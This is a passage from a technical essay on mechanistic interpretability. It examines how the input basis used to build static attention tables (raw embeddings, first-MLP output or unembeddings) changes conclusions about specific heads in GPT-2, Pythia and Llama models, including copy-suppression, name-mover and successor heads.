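The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the score. Migliarini proposes that L1H5 avoids identical tokens because their vectors extend along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) notes that if a model uses one matrix for both queries and keys, a token's score for itself is a squared length times a positive constant, so it can never be negative. GPT-2 has separate query and key matrices, so this score can be negative.

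A negative score isn't quite what avoidance requires, though. Softmax compares the scores within a row, so "red" avoids itself if its own score is lower than the score for "blue", whatever the sign of either. Let x be the vector for "red" and y the vector for "blue", and suppose each scores the other above itself. Then

xᵀ W_QK y > xᵀ W_QK x and yᵀ W_QK x > yᵀ W_QK y.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

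(x − y)ᵀ W_sym (x − y) < 0.

This mutual avoidance therefore requires negative eigenvalues, and they must act on the difference between the two tokens. The part that "red" and "blue" share should lie mostly along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, because otherwise nothing would make the head attend more to "blue" than to an unrelated word.

A matrix with one eigenvalue of +1 and one of −1 shows how much depends on the vectors. The score for x and y is then x1 y1 − x2 y2. Compare two sets of inputs:

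| "red" | "blue" | "red" scores itself | "red" scores "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | −3 | −5 |

The weights are identical in both rows, and half their eigenvalues are negative. With the vectors in the top row, the head attends more to "blue" than to "red", although the score of "red" for itself is positive. With the vectors in the bottom row, it attends more to "red", although the score of "red" for itself is negative.

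Migliarini's evidence from the weights was that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues of W_sym with the largest absolute values are negative. But about half would be negative in a random head too. O'Desky (2026) proved in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* that exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues are negative. In GPT-2 Small, W_sym has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, and the other 640 are zero.

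A short calculation shows where the even split comes from. A token's score for itself is the dot product of its query and its key, and any dot product is a difference of two squared lengths:

(W_Q x) · (W_K x) = ¼ |W_Q x + W_K x|² − ¼ |W_Q x − W_K x|².

Each squared length is a sum of 64 squares, one for each of the head's dimensions. The first squared length contributes 64 positive eigenvalues and the second contributes 64 negative ones, provided that the rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent, which is true of almost all matrices. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in every head. These heads include L3H0, which matches identical tokens almost perfectly but has the same eigenvalue counts as a head that avoids them.

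The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative because they vary between heads. O'Desky classed about 37% of GPT-2 Small's heads as leaning positive, 29% as leaning negative and 34% as roughly balanced. But a head that leans negative avoids identical tokens only if the differences between related tokens fall along the relevant eigenvectors, and we can't tell whether they do from the eigenvalues alone.

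Migliarini's steering test does use the token vectors. It multiplies every negative eigenvalue of W_sym by a factor α, rebuilds the matrix and recalculates the table from E. As α fell from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, the scores on the diagonal rose, while scores between related tokens stayed high. The post describes this as direct causal control over whether tokens attend to themselves.

The rise on the diagonal is weak evidence. Each negative eigenvalue either lowers a token's score for itself or leaves it unchanged, so shrinking those eigenvalues can't lower any diagonal score, even in a head that never avoided identical tokens. The survival of the categories is more interesting because the algebra doesn't guarantee it, and it suggests that what related tokens share lies mostly along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. In the top row of the example above, setting α to 0 gives "red" and "blue"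 a score of 4 each, and setting it to −0.5 gives "red" 4.5 and "blue" 3.5.

The test also changes only a table, not the running model. Putting the altered matrix back into GPT-2 and measuring attention on text would be a stronger test of causal control. Another useful check would be to calculate (x − y)ᵀ W_sym (x − y) for pairs of related tokens and compare the results with those for heads that don't avoid identical tokens. I expect most of the values for L1H5 to be negative, given its table, but the comparison would show how unusual that is.

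Migliarini didn't publish a table for L1H5 built from raw embeddings, so this head can't count as a case where the input basis reversed a conclusion. The closest evidence comes from an ablation that replaces MLP0's output with its average. L1H5 then receives each token's raw embedding plus a constant vector, the position vector and the first layer's attention output, and its pattern gets worse. Raw embeddings therefore don't seem to be enough for the full behaviour. But the score gets worse whether the head loses track of categories or starts attending to identical tokens, so a raw-embedding table might show matching, avoidance or neither.

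## The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small

Only the first layer can change L1H5's input, but L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) runs after ten complete layers. By then, the vector at each position contains a forecast of the next token as well as information about the current one. Anyone who builds a QK table for this head has to decide which of the two the query should represent. McDougall and colleagues tried both. The head looks like a mediocre matcher of identical tokens when the query represents the current token, and like a nearly perfect detector of predictions when it represents the forecast.

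### What the head does

In the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love" as the next word. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call it copy suppression when a head attends to a token in the text that earlier components predict will come next, and lowers that token's logit.

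To check how typical this is, they replaced the head's output with its average and looked at the 5% of predictions in OpenWebText where the head had mattered most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the cases they sampled, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. For example, after "successfully stopped cocaine and", the model was about to predict "cocaine" again, but the next word was "alcohol".

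The head helps most in those cases. Across ordinary text, it harms almost as many predictions as it helps, which isn't surprising, since writers sometimes repeat a word.

Most of the benefit comes from the head's direct effect on the logits, which is the only effect an OV table describes. Removing that effect raises the average loss by about 0.010, while removing the head's influence on later layers raises it by only 0.0016.

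Experiments on a narrower task show how easily someone could mistake the head's function. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact that GPT-2 Small has memorized. L10H7 and another late head, L11H10, accounted for 33% and 37% of the total suppression of the false answer, and removing both cut the model's factual recall from 4.13% to 0.65%. Both heads attend mainly to the false word rather than to anything that supports the true one, although the suppression and recall figures alone might suggest that they favour the truth. A follow-up, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), replaced the false statements with true ones and concluded that such heads probably suppress repeated words whether or not they are correct.

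### Which tokens it suppresses

For the OV side, McDougall and colleagues used MLP0's output alone as the input:

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E).

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten most suppressed in their own columns, compared with 0.02% expected by chance. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

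They then checked for the same pattern in real text, using every case where L10H7 gave at least 10% of its attention to an earlier token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits the head's direct effect lowered most. Here the head's input was the full residual stream, including what the context had added, so the agreement suggests that MLP0's output is a reasonable substitute for that input on the value side.

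The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because each vocabulary token counts once in the table but counts in the text sample every time the head attends to it. The percentages could therefore differ even with a perfect static input.

In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as a plural, a capitalized form or another form of the same verb. After "the biggest private", for example, the head attended to an earlier "prisons" and lowered "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a small group of related tokens, and this will matter when we try to rebuild its attention.

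They report the OV score only for MLP0's output, so we can't tell from it whether a table built from raw embeddings would have hidden the suppression. The reversal for L10H7 was measured only on the QK side.

### How the inputs change the attention result

These are the median diagonal ranks for L10H7's QK table, from the same calculation that gave the ranks for L3H0 but with the head's query and key biases included:

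| Query vector | Keys: W_E | Keys: W_E plus MLP0 output | Keys: MLP0 output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 4,005 | 64 | 65 |
| W_E plus MLP0 output | 4,171 | 78 | 79 |
| W_U | 166 | 1 | 1 |

With raw embeddings on both the query and key sides, the typical token's match with itself ranks about 4,000th out of 50,257. This is better than chance but too weak to support an account of the head.

With MLP0's output as the key, the rank improves to 65. The head now looks like a duplicate token head, though a much worse one than L3H0, whose median rank with the same inputs is 2. A researcher who used effective embeddings for keys but still used token embeddings for queries could easily stop here and describe L10H7 as loosely matching identical tokens.

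With W_U as the query, the median rank is 1. In the version without biases, 95.72% of tokens rank first in their own row, and about 2,150 don't. The reversal is a measured result, since all the numbers in the table use the same weights and summary score.

Changing only the key basis improves the rank from 4,005 to 65, and changing only the query basis improves it to 166. For L3H0, by contrast, using W_U for the query makes the match far worse once the keys include MLP0's output.

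Changing the query also changes what the diagonal measures. With an embedding as the query, each row stands for the token at the attending position, and the diagonal shows whether "and" would attend to an earlier "and". With an unembedding vector, each row stands for the token the model is predicting at that position, and the diagonal shows whether a prediction of "love" would make the head attend to "love". The head can score poorly in the first table and well in the second because the tables describe how it would respond to two different things that its input might contain.

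### Why a late query carries a prediction

The model's output at each position depends on the final residual stream at that position, so the layers must turn a vector that initially identifies the current token into one that predicts the next.

Researchers can follow this change with the logit lens, which applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to an intermediate state as if the model had stopped there. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* used it on 60 prompts to find the rank of the model's final top prediction at each of eleven layers of GPT-2 Small. The median rank stayed between 1 and 43 in the main test. The early-layer results are unreliable because a bias term that favours common tokens makes them look better than they should. Removing that term worsened the first layer's median rank from 43 to 910. But in a repeat of the test, the lens was almost perfect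 at the last of the eleven layers, which is near L10H7.

L10H7 might not respond to a prediction in the stream, so McDougall and colleagues also tested whether it does. They used the kind of sentence studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which John and Mary go somewhere, Mary gives something away, and the next word should be "John". Heads in layer 9 called name movers write that answer into the stream at the last position. L10H7 then attends to "John" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to L10H7's input with one recorded on sentences with other names, the head attended almost equally to "John" and "Mary" (a difference of 0.08). Its greater attention to "John" therefore comes mostly from the name movers' prediction.

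This explanation depends on the order of the heads. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found heads in a small list-sorting model that look like a copying head paired with a copy-suppressing one, with similar QK tables. But the two heads work in parallel, so neither can receive the other's output. An unembedding vector representing the copying head's prediction would therefore be the wrong query input for that suppressing head, even though its QK table resembles the one in GPT-2.

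Copying seems to come first during training too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that, in three models with 160 million to 1 billion weights, components were already doing harm by promoting a repeated name before the main suppressing head developed.

### Does weight tying create the match?

One objection is that the head might just be matching similar vectors. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so W_U and W_E come from the same matrix, and an unembedding query is close to the token's own embedding.

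McDougall and colleagues answered this by using MLP0's output in both the query and key inputs. The median rank is 78 when both inputs are W_E plus MLP0's output, and 4,005 when both are raw embeddings. A head that compares vectors for similarity should do well in both cases, since the two inputs are identical. L10H7 instead does best when they have different forms. Its weights seem to translate between the direction that predicts a token and MLP0's representation of that token.

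Tying doesn't give every late head such a match either. For the name movers, one layer earlier, the best median rank across all combinations of inputs is 561.

A subtler version of the objection is harder to dismiss: the current token's raw embedding may still be in the stream at the attending position, and an unembedding query might succeed because it resembles that embedding. The table would then show a response to the current token rather than to a prediction. The relevant comparison is the W_E row, whose rank of 65 is much worse than 1. We still need to explain why the two rows differ, given that W_E and W_U start out as the same matrix.

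The difference comes from the same weight processing that separated the two rows for L3H0. Let z be the final residual stream after LayerNorm has centred it and divided it by its standard deviation, γ the learned scales, and e_t the embedding of token t. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on z, the logit for t is

(γ ⊙ z) · e_t = z · (γ ⊙ e_t).

The direction that raises t's logit is therefore γ ⊙ e_t, not e_t itself. Softmax also ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, which is the reason that TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the library's main class, gives for subtracting the average over the vocabulary. The processed vector is

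u_t = γ ⊙ e_t − average of γ ⊙ e_s over all tokens s.

The raw embedding of "love" is therefore not the vector that best represents a prediction of "love", even in a tied model. The improvement from 65 to 1 is consistent with L10H7 responding to predictions.

That explanation remains unproven, because subtracting the average alone might produce the improvement. Doing so removes the kind of shared component that may also have hurt L3H0's ranks. Based on Arora's average cosine similarity of 0.225, that component would make up √0.225, or about 47%, of each raw embedding's length if all the embeddings were equally long. Ranking the table again with centred raw embeddings, but without γ, would separate the two explanations. McDougall and colleagues don't report that test.

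I think the experiment with the name movers is the better answer, because it changes the prediction without changing the current token. The earlier test supports the same conclusion, since deleting W_E after the first MLP had little effect on the later layers.

A model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, such as Pythia, would avoid the problem. But McDougall and colleagues identified Pythia's weaker suppressing heads from their effects on text and didn't publish a rank table for them. They repeated the static test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, using W_U for queries and W_E plus MLP0's output for keys. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. GPT-2 Medium also has tied matrices, so the objection remains, but the result shows that these inputs can pick out suppressing heads before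 anyone runs the model.

### How well the static keys match the running model

A token can rank first in the table and still get little attention, because the table compares vocabulary tokens only with one another. In a real text, L10H7 attends to the first position by default. In *SERI MATS 2023 Streamlit pages*, the notes that accompany the project's code, McDougall attributes this default to the query bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to every query. The residual stream at the first position has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to 0.47 with this bias, whatever token is there, while at every other position the similarity is negative. A prediction therefore has to be strong enough to draw attention away from the first position, and the ranks don't show whether it is.

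McDougall and colleagues tested the keys in the running model. They returned to the 5% of predictions where L10H7 was most useful and chose the two tokens it attended to most, leaving out the start token. The head gave these tokens an average attention of 0.21. For each one, they replaced the key input k with its projection onto the token's effective embedding:

k → (k · ê) ê,

where ê is the effective embedding scaled to length 1. This keeps as much of that direction as the real state contains and discards everything else.

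If the effective embedding captured everything that mattered, attention would have stayed about the same, but the median change was −0.09, and a quarter of the tokens lost at least 0.19. These losses are large relative to the average of 0.21, even though the same kind of key had produced a median rank of 1.

For a closer approximation, they ran the model with each token attending only to itself and the start token, and recorded each token's residual stream just before L10H7. They call this the context-free residual state. It still gives each token a vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding words, but it includes what the MLPs in layers 1 to 9 add and anything the heads write when a token attends to itself or the start token. When they projected onto this state, the median change was −0.06.

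The layers between MLP0 and L10H7 therefore change the key in ways that affect the head. The context-free state recovers about a third of the median loss, and context presumably accounts for part of the rest. The rank table couldn't show this difference because the median rank was already 1 and could not improve.

The context-free state takes more compute to calculate than MLP0's output, since it requires running ten layers for every token in the vocabulary. It also has to be recalculated for a head in a different layer. MLP0's output is good enough to tell which token L10H7 prefers, but neither input is good enough to tell how much attention the token will get.

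### Rebuilding attention from predictions

On the query side, McDougall and colleagues projected the query onto the unembedding vector of the attended token. This also reduced attention substantially in many cases. To find out how much of the head's overall effect survives such a restriction, they compared several ablations using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical. If D is the average divergence from the normal model after an ablation, and D_0 is the average after replacing the head's entire direct effect with its mean, the share of the effect that survives is

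1 − D / D_0.

The projection ablation recalculates L10H7's attention pattern and leaves the OV side untouched. For each earlier token T, it computes the attention score from only the part of the attending position's residual stream that lies along T's unembedding vector. Only 25% of the head's effect survived, whereas most of it should have if L10H7 detected predictions solely through those directions.

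Many of the failures involved names and other capitalized words. The real head made a capitalized word its main target nine times as often as the rebuilt version did. One plausible reason is that the head also attends to tokens that are related to the predicted token but not identical to it. If a text contains "Berkeley" without a space before it, GPT-2 splits it into "Ber" and "keley", and the model may later predict the single token " Berkeley", with a leading space. L10H7 can then attend to "keley", but a projection onto the unembedding of "keley" alone may miss much of the prediction.

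McDougall and colleagues therefore projected onto the space spanned by the unembeddings of T and its relatives. They also fitted two numbers for each vocabulary token, one to multiply its attention score and one to add to it. Together, these changes raised the figure to 61%.

The 61% is only partly a static result, because it depends on a fit with about 100,000 adjustable numbers for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The fit can correct for anything that makes the head consistently attend more or less to a given token. McDougall and colleagues evaluated it on text they hadn't used for fitting, so memorization alone doesn't explain the result. But they don't give separate results for the two changes, so we can't tell how much the related words contributed.

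Their headline figure, 76.9%, comes from a different ablation, which keeps the attention percentages from the model's forward pass. On the QK side, it only filters them. At each position, it keeps the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that are most likely to come next according to the logit lens, and replaces the rest with averages. On the OV side, it projects the head's output from each token onto that token's unembedding vector and keeps the result only if it lowers that token's logit.

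| What the ablation preserves | Share of the head's effect that survives |
|---|---|
| Real attention, but only to the most strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Real attention, but only the suppression of the attended token | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention rebuilt from the attended token's unembedding direction | 25% |
| Attention rebuilt with related words and fitted terms for each token | 61% |

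The most useful comparison is between the filter (95.2%) and the projection (25%), since both ablations restrict only the attention side. The filter shows that the tokens that matter to L10H7 are nearly always tokens the model is predicting. The projection tests whether the head attends to them through their unembedding vectors, and that explanation is mostly insufficient. Citing 76.9% to support the W_U query table would therefore use evidence about the head's behaviour to support a claim about its input.

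The 76.9% should also be compared with the scores of other heads, not just with zero. The filter and the OV projection preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 scores highest when the two are combined. The result depends on the measure too, since the combined ablation preserves 82% of the effect by the average benefit to the loss but only 45% by the absolute change in loss on each prediction.

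### The missing part of the query

The sentences about John and Mary show most clearly what the unembedding query leaves out. McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between L10H7's attention scores for the two names into contributions from earlier components. The largest contributions came from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, on the query side and from MLP0 on the key side, which supports using MLP0 for the keys. The researchers then split each name mover's output into parts parallel and perpendicular to the unembedding of "John". For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the difference.

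The unembedding direction does affect attention. Adding more of L9H9's output along that direction to L10H7's query input made L10H7 attend more to "John". But the name movers' output outside that direction has at least as much influence, and a W_U table can't include it.

The part perpendicular to the unembedding direction doesn't seem to serve a separate function. Across the predictions where L10H7 is most useful, when attention depended heavily on the unembedding direction, it tended to depend on the perpendicular part too. If the head sometimes attended for an unrelated reason, we would expect cases where attention depended only on the perpendicular part, but these were rare.

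McDougall tried two explanations for the perpendicular part. The first was that it represents variants of the name, such as "mary" for " Mary", but including the variants didn't help. The second was that it is an indirect prediction, which raises the right logit only after a later MLP has processed it. When McDougall passed the perpendicular part through the remaining MLPs, their output favoured the correct name, but only weakly. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains attention through learned features instead of token vectors. This method could be used to look for the missing input without assuming that it corresponds to any token's unembedding.

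## Heads that copy names or produce successors, across models

McDougall and colleagues compared input bases for L10H7's attention table but not for its OV table, and other work on OV tables also lacks this comparison. Researchers have used OV tables to identify heads that copy names, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or link countries to capitals, in models with 31 million to 70 billion weights. Most of them used vectors that had passed through the first MLP instead of raw embeddings, and two teams chose an input because it gave better results.

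### A copy score from real sentences

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified the name movers before examining their weights. The researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing other names. Doing this to L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, while doing it to L10H7 or L11H10 increased the lead. The first three heads gave the right name 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81).

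To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated a copy score from the OV matrices:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record the residual stream at each name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply the recorded vector by the head's OV matrix, as if the head gave that position all its attention.
3. Apply the final LayerNorm and then the unembedding to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. (The paper lists these two operations in the opposite order, but GPT-2 applies LayerNorm first.)
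4. Check whether the name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logits of names they attend to, so the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix to make the most suppressed tokens rank highest. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

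Five random tokens would include the right name only about 0.01% of the time, so even the average head is far above chance. A likely reason is that GPT-2 Small has many more name-copying heads than these three. Elhelo and Geva later counted 24 among its 144 heads, which would raise the average.

Because the input comes from real sentences, it includes some context. At the second "John", for example, L0H1 has already attended to the first. But the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the recorded state lacks what the eight or nine layers in between would add. The high scores show that the OV matrices can reproduce a name from this early state. The paper doesn't report scores for the raw embedding, so we can't tell whether that would also have been enough.

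### From Monday to Tuesday

A head's OV matrix can also map a token to a different one. Gould and colleagues looked for successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence. They used the table

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E),

so each token has one fixed vector, with no sentence around it. For "Monday", the raw embedding passes through MLP0, then W_OV, then W_U, which gives a logit for every token. The head passes if "Tuesday" gets the highest logit of the seven days.

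Gould and colleagues repeated this for numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", months, letters, and abbreviated days and months. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and heads that score above 50% are called successor heads.

Comparing "Tuesday" with only the other six days, rather than the whole vocabulary, makes this test easier to pass. Numbers written as digits also make up about two-thirds of the basic list, so a head could qualify on those alone. Even so, few heads qualify. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next best, and GPT-2 Large had no successor head. These differences would not appear if the input made every head look like a successor head.

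Since MLP0 is part of the calculation, it might do the incrementing itself, with the head only passing on the result. Gould and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with a tuned lens, which is trained to estimate the model's final prediction from an intermediate state. Applied just after MLP0, the lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It instead gave common continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". So MLP0's output isn't already a prediction of the successor, although it could still contain the successor in a form the lens doesn't pick up.

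MLP0's output seems to arrange tokens so that one matrix can increment several kinds of sequence. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to split each vector into a part for the token's place in its sequence and a part for the type of sequence, then combined the place of one token with the sequence type of another. In held-out tests, the combined vector always decoded to the expected token, and the successor head produced the expected successor from it 90% of the time. A matrix that moves the place forward by one could therefore turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February". Gould and colleagues don't report whether raw embeddings have the same arrangement.

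They publish successor scores only for the table with MLP0, not for the one built from raw embeddings. Comparing the two would be especially useful for Pythia, because it uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its raw embedding may work better as an input.

MLP0(W_E) describes MLP0's output more accurately in Pythia than in GPT-2. Pythia's attention heads and MLP work in parallel within each layer, so MLP0 receives the embedding before any head has added context. Pythia also doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream. The formula therefore gives MLP0's exact output for each token, though later heads also receive the raw embedding and other layers' outputs.

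Evidence from real text supports the label for L12H0. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts in which the next token continued a numbered list, and measured each head's direct effect on the correct logit. L12H0 contributed the most in all 64. In a random sample of Pythia's training text, however, succession accounted for only about 38% of the total loss reduction from the head, which also had other uses, such as completing acronyms. The successor score couldn't have revealed these other uses, whatever the input, because it only compares tokens within a sequence.

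### One score for twenty relations

Elhelo and Geva extended this approach to 20 relations, including country to capital, word to first letter and English to Spanish. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), gives each head a relation score: its top-k hit rate on a list of pairs such as France and Paris. To find heads that suppress a relation, they take the k lowest outputs instead. They use a larger k for Meta's Llama-3.1 models (3 for copying and 25 for most other relations) than for the other models, because Llama's vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word.

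A head needs seven correct pairs to reach Elhelo and Geva's 15% threshold on GPT-2's list of 43 countries and capitals. To check that heads don't reach this threshold by chance, they replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same mean and spread. In five of their six main models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

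The formula in the paper's main text uses raw embeddings, but an appendix says that Elhelo and Geva first passed them through LayerNorm and the first MLP in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, the largest of the six main models. They made an exception for heads in the first layer, which run before that MLP. For Llama-3.1 70B they used raw embeddings because they "observed better results" without the MLP, but they give no figures for the comparison.

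Differences in the input, k and the list of words make comparisons between models difficult. The reported number of heads that copy tokens in general is 35 in GPT-2 XL, 2 in Llama-3.1 8B and 1 in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads. The low count for the 70B model might reflect how it works, but it could also come from any of these differences.

### How well the tables predict running models

Elhelo and Geva tested their scores in two ways. First, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last token. They calculated the same hit rate from these outputs and correlated it with the static score across all heads in the model.

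They did this once with normal attention and once with each head attending only to the last token. The restricted version is the better test of the input basis because its main difference from the static calculation is the input vector, which comes from the real residual stream. With normal attention, the result also depends on where the head attends.

These are the correlations for some of the relations:

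| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, restricted attention | Llama-3.1 8B, normal attention | Llama-3.1 70B, restricted attention | Llama-3.1 70B, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

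In Llama-3.1 8B, the static score predicts very well which heads copy names in these prompts. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.36 once the heads can attend to other tokens, so the drop comes from attention, not from the choice of input vector. The weak result for occupations and workplaces (such as "farmer" and "farm") may only mean that the 8B model has no head specialized in this relation, since none scored above 0.10.

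Raw embeddings do surprisingly well in the 70B model. With restricted attention, its correlations are higher than the 8B model's in 13 of 19 relations and lower in 5. But both the model and the input differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show that raw embeddings are better for either model.

Even when the correlation is high, a head's static score can also differ from how often it performs the relation. In GPT-2 Small, L8H11 has a static name-copying score of 0.88. When the model runs, it scores 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on prompts that give examples of names being repeated. The OV table correctly shows what L8H11 can do when it attends to a name, but not how often it will attend to one.

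MAPS also identified all the heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* called name movers or negative name movers. It found 21 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small, 6 of which were backup heads that take over if someone disables the name movers. For the remaining heads, static and measured scores had a correlation of 0.94 when attention was restricted to the name. This suggests these heads can copy names but usually do something else in the sentences about John and Mary.

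For the second test, Elhelo and Geva disabled the heads with the highest scores for a relation, then measured the model's accuracy on a task that requires it. They compared this with disabling the same number of random heads. The results varied widely:

| Model | Task | Heads disabled | Normal accuracy | Without top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
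| Llama-3.1 8B | Name copying | 70 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Name copying | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Disabling the 75 heads in Pythia 12B removed at least 32% of its normal accuracy on each of the ten tasks tested. This result is especially convincing because accuracy on two unrelated tasks stayed around 90%. In the Llama models, the loss exceeded 10% on only 7 of 11 tasks for the 8B version and 5 of 11 for the 70B version. On the other tasks, the scores may have picked out the wrong heads, or other parts of the model may have been able to do the same job. The 70B model is the only one whose heads were scored using raw embeddings as input, so it would be useful to know whether using the first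 MLP's output picks out heads that matter more.

The disabling test supports the ranking of heads more than it supports the 15% threshold. In Pythia 12B, 31 heads met the threshold for the country-to-capital relation, but Elhelo and Geva disabled 75. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the 31 heads were enough to explain the model's ability, or that 15% was the right threshold.

### Is it circular to choose the input with the best results?

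A researcher might try both raw embeddings and the first MLP's output, keep whichever gives higher scores, and then cite those scores as evidence of what the heads do. This seems circular, because the researcher has assumed that the heads perform some recognizable function and chosen the input that makes them appear to perform it.

Elhelo and Geva's choice for Llama-3.1 70B is open to this objection. So is the analysis in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, which includes the first MLP in the input because this "gives better results" than the embedding alone. With that input, the paper finds that only one of three heads maps objects to broader categories. Neither paper publishes results for the rejected input.

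Chance can't explain most of the high scores. If a random matrix has probability p of reaching the threshold with each of two inputs, its probability of reaching it with at least one is at most 2p. In GPT-2 XL, p is about 0.4%, based on the random-matrix test. Even if Elhelo and Geva had tried two inputs for every head and kept the better result, we would expect at most about ten of the 1,200 heads to reach the threshold by chance, far fewer than the 250 they found.

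A more serious problem is that a high score shows only that the OV matrix can turn certain vectors into the right answers. The running model might never give the head those vectors, or might add others that cancel the effect. Low scores are also inconclusive, since the two heads that failed to map objects to categories might succeed with their real inputs.

For the relations where they succeed, the tests on running models are good evidence that the chosen input is related to what the heads receive. Both tests measure the model's behaviour without using the static vectors. If the chosen input were largely unrelated, it would be hard to explain a correlation of 0.95, or why disabling the top-scoring heads eliminates a model's knowledge of capitals but leaves other abilities intact.

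But these tests validate only the input that the researchers kept. The rejected input might have passed them too, or done better on some relations. Whether the choice was circular also depends on what Elhelo and Geva meant by "better results", which they don't specify. If they chose the input that agreed best with the running model, they were calibrating, which is legitimate as long as they tested the choice on relations they hadn't used to make it. If they chose the input with the highest relation scores, the circularity objection applies.

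Their comparison across models is harder to defend. They observe that the highest scores for several relations are similar in models with different architectures and training data, including Llama-3.1 70B, and take this as support for the idea that different networks learn similar functions. But if they chose the 70B model's input because it raised the scores, that choice may have contributed to the similarity.

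The name movers are less vulnerable to the objection because the researchers had already found them by intervening on the running model. A favourable input could have inflated their copy scores, but it couldn't have affected which heads were identified. Gould and colleagues instead used the static score to find successor heads in many models, and their most detailed tests on real text concern one head in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence for most of the other successor heads therefore depends more on the choice of input.

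### Scores with the same name but different inputs

Researchers still haven't settled on a standard input for these scores. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) keeps the earlier definitions when it applies the copy score from *Interpretability in the Wild* and the MLP0-based successor score to Pythia models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also study Pythia but calculate an "OV copy score" from raw embeddings.

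The definitions differ in what counts as success as well as in the input:

| Source | Input | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | State after the first MLP, recorded at a name | Is the name among the top 5 logits? |
| *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* | State after the first MLP, recorded at the last token of a prompt | Is the next item, or another item from the sequence, among the top 5 logits? |
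| Gould and colleagues | MLP0's output alone | Does the next item have the highest logit in its sequence? |
| Elhelo and Geva | First MLP's output, or W_E for Llama-3.1 70B | Is the related token among the top k logits? |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | W_E | What is the average logit over 200 random token pairs? |

Two of these sources use the term "successor score" but define it differently, so a head could get different results from them even if the input made no difference. One requires the correct answer to rank in the top five of the whole vocabulary, while the other requires it to rank first among items of the same kind.

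The copy scores that Bayat Makou and colleagues report are at most 0.12, although four of their five models copied the right token from earlier in the text more than 95% of the time. It would be tempting to blame the raw embeddings. But for a source token s and a target token t, their score is the average of

u_tᵀ W_OV e_s,

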